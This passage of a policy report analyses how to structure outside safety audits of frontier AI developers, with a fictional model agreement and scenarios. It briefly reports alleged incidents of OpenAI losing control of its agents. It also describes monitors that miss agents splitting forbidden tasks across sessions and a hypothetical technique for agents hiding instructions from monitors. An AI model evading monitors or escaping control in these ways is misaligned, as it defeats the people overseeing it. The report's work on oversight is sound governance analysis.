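A developer might still insist on some protection against rivals that refuse audits. If its contract said only that it could leave "if competitors do not accept similar scrutiny", it could leave almost at will, because some company always refuses. A usable condition would need to be more specific.

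- **The rivals.** The contract should list them by name and let the parties update the list once a year. Anthropic's list might be Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.
- **The evidence.** Signed agreements, published audit reports and statements by rivals' auditors should count if they are less than a year old. The developer's own impression of its rivals should not.
- **The judge.** A trustee with no stake in any of the companies should decide. The auditor is badly placed to do it, since METR, for example, would be judging Anthropic's request partly on what it had learned in confidence at OpenAI.

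If the trustee agrees that the named rivals have fallen behind, the developer should get temporary relief that matches its complaint. For example, a developer worried about trade secrets could withhold its training methods from the auditor for six months while still giving it access to safety monitoring. Unresolved audit findings should stay open, because a rival's refusal to hire an auditor doesn't fix a flaw in this developer's safeguards.

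Conditions about rivals can also raise standards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more to put in place, although it need not delay a model to do so. A similar clause in OpenAI's agreements could require the company to offer its auditors whatever access Anthropic gives METR.

### The end clause of 2023

The eight White House commitments of July 2023, which included outside testing, also depended partly on rivals. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* limits commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the testing commitment covers nearly every major model since. If it means the time of each release, a company that releases the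 second-best model owes no outside testing for it, so any developer can lose the duty by falling behind its rivals.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so the signing of a bill would not be enough to end them. This is better than most later commitments, which don't say when they end. But the companies did not specify who decides whether a regulation is similar enough, whether a state or foreign law counts, or whether a law on one of the eight subjects ends only that commitment or all of them. In practice, each company decides for itself. The administration that collected the commitments left office in January 2025, and the document is now in its web archive.

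They also made no provision for a law being repealed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A company that had treated Biden's order as a replacement for its promise would then have been bound by neither.

### What the new laws ask of auditors

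Few of the laws that might replace a voluntary audit actually require one.

| Law or code | Outside scrutiny | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer publishes how it uses outside assessors, but need not hire one | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly published safety plans and incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | 2028 |
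| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | Legal duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. Under early drafts of SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Developers can now hire almost anyone who claims to be independent, and a register would help with that, but neither draft would require a developer to keep an auditor.

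SB 53 can make a promise harder to abandon. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A developer that described its outside audits in its framework could not drop them without disclosing the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the rule may not cover promises it makes only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

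The EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches early and cannot find anyone suitable. There are so few capable evaluators that a company might honestly be unable to find one.

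Even when a law requires audits, they may begin after a developer's own promise has ended. Suppose a governor signs an audit law in August 2026, its audits begin in January 2028, and a developer treats its promise as replaced on the day of signing. For about 17 months, neither the promise nor the law requires an audit, and a developer that releases a model every eight weeks releases nine. If the first audit is not due until the end of 2028, the gap is 28 months and 15 releases. A promise that lasts until the law "comes into force" could still leave a gap. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a year before its duties for general-purpose models applied and two years before the European Commission could enforce them.

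A statutory audit may also check something different from a voluntary one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked Congress to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the safety rules, including their own published frameworks. Such an auditor might confirm that OpenAI ran every test it had promised. METR's engagement at OpenAI examines whether a model misbehaved during a particular training run, so a company could pass the first audit and fail the second.

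OpenAI also proposed that qualified outsiders, certified by the federal testing unit CAISI, periodically assess the most capable developers' internal models and monitoring, which would be closer to what OpenAI's auditors do now. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI would benefit because the federal law would displace state laws on the same risks, including SB 53 and SB 315. But if Congress cancelled the Illinois audits before federal ones began, there would be a second gap.

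The EU has a clearer rule for replacing its code of practice. Companies can rely on the code until a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, is published. An audit agreement could set an equally clear end point for each promise. The promise would end only after an auditor had delivered its first legally required report on the same subject, and only if a named outsider found that the law gave auditors at least as much access and freedom to publish as the agreement did. If a court struck down the law or a legislature repealed it, the promise would take effect again.

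### California's suit against OpenAI

A court could also require outside oversight. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have done no damage outside the company.

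Besides a court order and the surrender of profits, the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for either. A judge could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, but the court order would probably still matter more.

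California wants the order to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Neither article mentions an outside auditor or monitor. The state's consumer law would allow a judge to appoint one, since it permits any order necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver to take control of assets. An order to maintain good monitoring would be hard to enforce if only OpenAI could see whether the monitoring worked.

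California's lawyers say they don't know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered their detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had cooperated constructively and would continue to do so.

OpenAI's voluntary audits might help it avoid compulsory ones. It announced its four audit agreements on the day California sued, and a California judge can refuse to issue an order if the defendant has stopped the conduct in good faith and is unlikely to resume it. OpenAI could cite the agreements as evidence of this, avoid an order, and let the agreements expire a few months later. The state should therefore seek a settlement or order that requires the audits to continue for a fixed number of years.

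### A new owner

An audit contract normally survives a stock listing or a purchase of the developer's shares, because the company that signed it is still the same legal entity. In an ordinary American merger, the surviving company inherits the contracts of the one that disappears. The new owner can still use any right the old one had to end the contract, and may have less interest in the audit.

A sale of assets is more dangerous. A company that buys a model, rather than the business that made it, generally takes on only the duties it agrees to. The seller is still bound by the contract but no longer has a model for anyone to audit. A similar deal left little of Inflection AI, which had signed the 2023 commitments. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Microsoft had signed the same commitments, so the public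 lost little, but a company that hadn't signed them could have made the same deal.

An agreement can prevent this in a few ways:

- It should bind the parent company and every affiliate that trains or runs the covered models. California named both OpenAI's foundation and its operating company as defendants for much the same reason.
- The developer should not sell a covered model, or license it exclusively, unless the recipient signs the audit agreement first.
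- The auditor and a trustee should hear of the deal in confidence before it closes, early enough to check that the recipient has signed.
- Only the auditor should be able to end the agreement because the developer has changed hands.

The auditor may change owners too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, and Anthropic's evaluator Faculty belongs to Accenture, one of Anthropic's business partners. If a developer or its partner buys the auditor, another auditor should take over the audit, and the old one should keep its access until the new one's begins.

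Public authorities have the most power over a developer when it needs their approval. In 2025 California's attorney general reached a deal that let OpenAI complete its conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure. The nonprofit kept its Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can now take disputes over access. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked the attorney general to revisit the deal, which it says did not protect OpenAI's charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The attorney general could also have made outside audits a condition of the deal. Authorities that review future AI mergers could require such audits more easily than a lone auditor could negotiate them.

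### Bankruptcy

An American company in bankruptcy can reject a contract that both sides are still performing. The rejection counts as a breach, so the auditor can claim damages, but as an unsecured creditor it usually recovers only a fraction of them. Courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that automatically end the agreement or increase the developer's duties on bankruptcy. In England, a liquidator can similarly disclaim an unprofitable contract.

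Licences of intellectual property are better protected. Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, anyone licensed to use a bankrupt company's copyrights, patents or trade secrets can choose to keep using them for the term of the licence. If the developer gave its auditor a licence to run the model for safety tests, and left a copy with a trustee, the auditor could probably continue testing after the developer had rejected the rest of the contract, but it could not make the developer fix anything. Nobody has tested how the section applies to model weights, although they very likely qualify as trade secrets.

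A bankruptcy judge can also approve a sale of the model that frees the buyer from many earlier claims. Privacy law offers a precedent for attaching conditions to such a sale. The online toy shop Toysmart promised never to share its customers' data, went bankrupt in 2000, and tried to sell its customer list. The FTC sued to stop the sale and negotiated a settlement under which only a buyer that took over the whole business and honoured the privacy promise could have the data. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress later provided for an ombudsman, who advises the judge when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. No such official represents people whom an unaudited AI model might harm, so the auditor or trustee would have to ask the judge to make the buyer accept the audit.

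## A model agreement from signing to release

Before an audit begins, a developer and an auditor could agree on how it will end, and auditors have already proposed some of the terms. Those proposals mostly cover access and publication, so most of the clauses on withdrawal have to come from other fields.

### What the proposals for AI audits cover

METR's October terms for embedded assessments cover staff interviews, publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to the Reuters story in NDTV. None of these requests is about how an assessment ends.

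METR relied on this kind of openness three weeks later. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it. After Anthropic made heavy redactions, METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded team's, according to ETV Bharat. The embedded team works under narrower redaction rules, so an agreement has to specify which work it governs.

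METR's 28 July post on investigating AI agents that misbehave comes closer to a test for completion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so one that began in the last month of a contract would probably outlast the auditor's access. METR's summary says the post covers the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings, but doesn't mention who could call off an investigation before it is finished.

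The AEF-1 standard, from an association of testing groups called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A longer agreement could adopt these as its minimum terms. Meeting them in one evaluation doesn't oblige a developer to commission another.

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the assumptions it rests on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also propose new reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Readers would then know when to stop trusting a finding, but an auditor whose engagement had ended would still need a contract to regain access.

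### The clauses

In this model agreement, Dunmore, an AI developer, engages Ashby, a nonprofit auditor, from 1 January 2027. An independent trustee signs as a full party and can enforce every clause. All three parties are fictional, and a lawyer would have to adapt the illustrative wording to the governing law.

**1. Scope**

> Ashby will test the safety claims in Schedule A for every model that Dunmore trains or uses during the term, including models it never releases. Dunmore will provide the records, systems and private staff interviews that Ashby needs. If Dunmore withholds any of these for ten working days after a written complaint, that counts as notice to leave the agreement.

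The list of claims follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which evaluators would confirm or refute a developer's safety claims, and the last sentence adapts the law on constructive dismissal.

**2. Length, renewal and early release**

The agreement runs until 31 December 2028, then renews for a year at a time unless either side gives notice at least 120 days before the term ends. Ashby may close a claim early once it has verified that claim, unless it needs the claim to check another.

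The fixed term follows Europe's minimum terms for financial auditors, and the rule on closing claims comes from *Freeman v. Pitts*.

**3. Grounds for ending early**

Dunmore may dismiss Ashby only if Ashby loses its independence, seriously breaches its security duties, or does incompetent work after a written warning. Disagreement with a finding or method is not grounds for dismissal. Ashby may leave if Dunmore blocks or misleads it, or if Ashby can no longer do the work. The trustee decides within 30 days whether there are grounds for dismissal or departure. A successor serves the rest of the term.

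The limits on dismissal come from Article 38 of the EU's audit directive.

**4. Notice**

> A side that wants to leave early gives the other side and the trustee 90 days' written notice, stating its ground for leaving. Access continues during the notice period. After a security breach, Dunmore may immediately suspend the people or systems involved for up to 30 days.

Ninety days leave room for the weeks or months that METR allowed for a full investigation in its July post.

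**5. No exit while a serious finding is open**

> A finding is serious if it shows that a safeguard in Schedule A could fail and cause grave harm. The trustee settles disputes about whether a finding is serious. While a serious finding is open, the term extends, and Dunmore's notice takes effect only when Ashby has verified the fix or a successor has taken over the finding. After a year, either side may ask the trustee to rule.

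The extension adapts the FTC's restarting clock.

**6. Public notice**

> Within four business days of any notice to leave or not to renew, each side publishes the date, who gave notice and the reason. Neither side needs the other's approval to publish, but neither may describe a weakness in enough detail for an attacker to use it.

The deadline comes from the SEC's Form 8-K, and Ashby's right to make its own statement comes from section 519 of Britain's Companies Act.

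**7. Final report**

Within 60 days of losing access, Ashby publishes a report that marks each finding as open, reported fixed or verified, and lists the access that Dunmore refused. Dunmore may correct errors and redact trade secrets and security details. Ashby may disclose what kind of evidence Dunmore removed and whether the report's conclusions depend on it.

The right to describe redactions extends the one METR had in its November assessment of Anthropic.

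**8. Handover**

> Ashby gives any successor its open findings, the evidence for them and its list of refused requests, but may keep its test questions secret. Dunmore consents to this handover now and will give the successor at least as much access as Ashby had.

Dunmore consents at signing because it may have a reason to refuse later, when PCAOB standards would still leave the choice to the company.

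**9. Funding**

Before Ashby starts, Dunmore pays the trustee $5 million, of which $4 million is for two years' work and $1 million is for later checks. The trustee pays Ashby monthly, whatever Ashby finds. The trustee returns $200,000 to Dunmore after the final report, and any remaining money three years after the audit ends. If the term extends, Dunmore pays for the extra months at the same rate.

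Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposed that developers pay into a common fund. An account held by a trustee gives some of the same protection to a single developer and its auditor.

**10. Surviving duties**

For three years after the audit ends, Dunmore keeps its logs and a working copy of each covered model, fixes open findings, and lets the auditor return to check them. Ashby keeps Dunmore's secrets for two years after learning them, or longer if they are trade secrets, but may still publish under clauses 6 and 7. Nobody on either side's audit team may join the other side within a year.

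This survival clause takes its confidentiality periods from OpenAI's published contracts and its cooling-off rule, which applies in both directions, from Brundage and colleagues.

**11. Reopener**

> During those three years, the trustee reopens a closed claim or finding if new evidence shows a serious danger, and announces the reopening. Evidence does not count as new if Dunmore clearly disclosed it before the closure.

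The second sentence follows EPA's standard Superfund settlement.

### A dismissal after a bad finding

In the first example, Dunmore plans to launch a model in November 2027, and Ashby reports a serious problem two months before.

| Date | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2027 | Ashby reports that Dunmore's monitoring misses agents that split a forbidden task across several sessions | 5 |
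| 12 October | Dunmore gives notice because a thief took an Ashby laptop holding its transcripts, and suspends the laptop's owner | 3, 4 |
| 18 October | Both sides publish statements; Ashby confirms the theft and adds that it had reported a serious finding four weeks before the notice | 6 |
| 11 November | The trustee accepts Dunmore's ground, because Ashby had not encrypted the laptop | 3 |
| 10 January 2028 | The 90 days run out, but the finding is still open and no successor is ready, so Ashby stays | 5 |
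| 1 February | A second auditor takes over the finding and the evidence, and Ashby's access ends | 5, 8 |
| 7 March | The second auditor discovers that Dunmore's fix blocks Ashby's original test but not a variation on it | 8 |
| 30 March | Ashby publishes its final report, with the finding marked open | 7 |
| 25 April | The second auditor verifies a new fix | 5 |
| 31 December 2028 | The original term ends with the second auditor in place | 2, 3 |

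If the contract had let Dunmore end it without a reason on 90 days' notice, Ashby's engagement would have ended on 10 January, eight weeks before anyone learned that the fix was incomplete. Without a successor to Ashby, probably nobody would have found out.

Dunmore's complaint about the laptop was genuine, but readers of the October statements couldn't tell whether it was also a convenient excuse. That matters less under these clauses, because Dunmore can't discard the finding even if it dismisses the auditor for losing its data.

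Under the agreement, Dunmore could still release the model in November without resolving the finding, but anyone who had read Ashby's statement would know that a serious problem had existed in September. A stricter agreement could block the release, but developers would be less likely to sign it, and any that did sign would have more reason to keep Ashby away from their weak points.

### Release in stages

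In the second example, Dunmore keeps Ashby for the full two years, and nobody steals a laptop. Schedule A has three claims: Dunmore's logs are complete, its monitoring misses no more than 2% of sabotage attempts, and its released models resist jailbreaks to an agreed standard.

On 31 March 2028 Ashby verifies the logs, but it keeps checking them because the other two claims depend on them. It closes the jailbreak claim on 30 June, six months early, and gives up its access to the jailbreak safeguards. On 25 August, eight days before the deadline, Dunmore announces that it won't renew. By 31 August both sides have published their reasons, and Ashby has confirmed that no serious finding is open.

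In October Ashby secretly plants 300 staged incidents in the logs, and the monitoring misses one. The 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 4.7/300, or 1.6%, within the 2% limit. Two misses would have raised the bound to 2.1%. Ashby could then have reported a serious finding, and the term would have continued past December.

Regular access ends on 31 December 2028. Ashby publishes its final report by 1 March 2029, and the trustee returns $200,000. Dunmore still has to keep its logs and old models. In February 2030 researchers publish a way for agents to hide instructions from monitors like Dunmore's, and it works on a covered model still in use. The trustee reopens the monitoring claim but leaves the jailbreak claim closed. Ashby comes back, spends $350,000 from the reserve, and verifies a repair in May.

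On 31 December 2031, five years after the agreement began, the trustee returns the remaining $450,000 and Dunmore's last duties end. Ashby must still protect any trade secrets it learned.

### What a developer could object to

Developers worry about leaks, with some reason. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security.

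Dunmore can suspend the people involved in a breach under clause 4 and dismiss a careless auditor under clause 3. It could also follow a suggestion by Brundage and colleagues and show its most sensitive material to only a few of Ashby's staff, on site and under a stricter secrecy agreement. If a rival still obtained a valuable training method, the agreement could not make it secret again, and suing Ashby might not cover the loss. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit, but possibly less than such a secret is worth.

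Clause 9 sets the cost at the start and returns any money the later checks don't use. The invented figure of $2 million a year falls between Brundage and colleagues' minimum for a moderate audit and what they expect a deep one to cost. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay that, but a smaller developer might not be able to. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) warns that assurance too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. She runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from a larger market, but her warning is reasonable. Clause 9 doesn't cover the time Dunmore's engineers spend answering questions, or the cost of a delayed launch if Dunmore chooses to fix a flaw first.

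An incompetent auditor might report a serious finding that is wrong, and a hostile one might call every finding serious so that Dunmore could never leave. Dunmore can take either dispute to the trustee. For incompetence, it must first give Ashby a written warning, so that it can't raise the problem for the first time after an unfavorable report. If Ashby is hostile but competent, Dunmore must keep it as auditor until the term ends.

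The trustee would have few standards for judging competence. Desai points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer. The trustee would need expert advice from the same small group of people who might be working for Ashby or Dunmore.

### What an auditor could object to

Even an unpaid auditor can gradually lose its independence, because its staff may come to share the outlook of the developer's employees they work beside. OpenAI and Anthropic have good rules about money, but these don't remove that risk. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results and that some assessors decline to be paid. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially.

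Clause 9 removes Dunmore's control over monthly payments, and clause 10 delays any move to a job at Dunmore. A pooled fund would go further, because no single developer could punish an auditor by withdrawing its money. Tech Policy Press suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. Its members would then be funding their own audits, so the fund would need trustees from outside the industry. Even then, Ashby would know that Dunmore could decline to renew in 2028. Clause 6 requires Dunmore to announce that decision and give a reason, but the reason could be as uninformative as wanting a new perspective.

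The auditor's other worry is that the developer will keep it on mainly for show. Dunmore could cite Ashby's presence in its press releases while giving it too little access to reach a conclusion. Clause 1 lets Ashby treat withheld access as an exit, and clause 6 then lets it explain publicly what happened. Clause 5 prevents only Dunmore from leaving, so Ashby can leave even while a serious finding is open.

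Even when the developer withholds nothing, an audit can also serve as cover if the audit team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Krell would still rather have METR inside Anthropic than not, and thinks the test is whether the number of embedded staff grows as the models become more capable. Schedule A could set a minimum team size that rises with each major model, with Dunmore paying the added cost, though there may not be enough qualified people to fill the larger team.

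Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. The clauses don't solve this, because although Dunmore must eventually fix any serious problem Ashby finds and can't hide it by dismissing Ashby, nothing obliges Dunmore to change what it releases in the meantime.

Clause 5 also assumes that an auditor can tell when a danger is gone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

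Her objection has less force against a claim about monitoring, which Ashby can test with planted incidents. If Schedule A included a claim that Dunmore's next model would never work against its developers, Ashby might find evidence against the claim but could not verify a fix. After a year, either side could ask the trustee to rule, and the trustee would have no better way to check than Ashby. It could release Dunmore from the commitment while the danger might still exist, or hold Dunmore to a standard that nobody knows how to meet.
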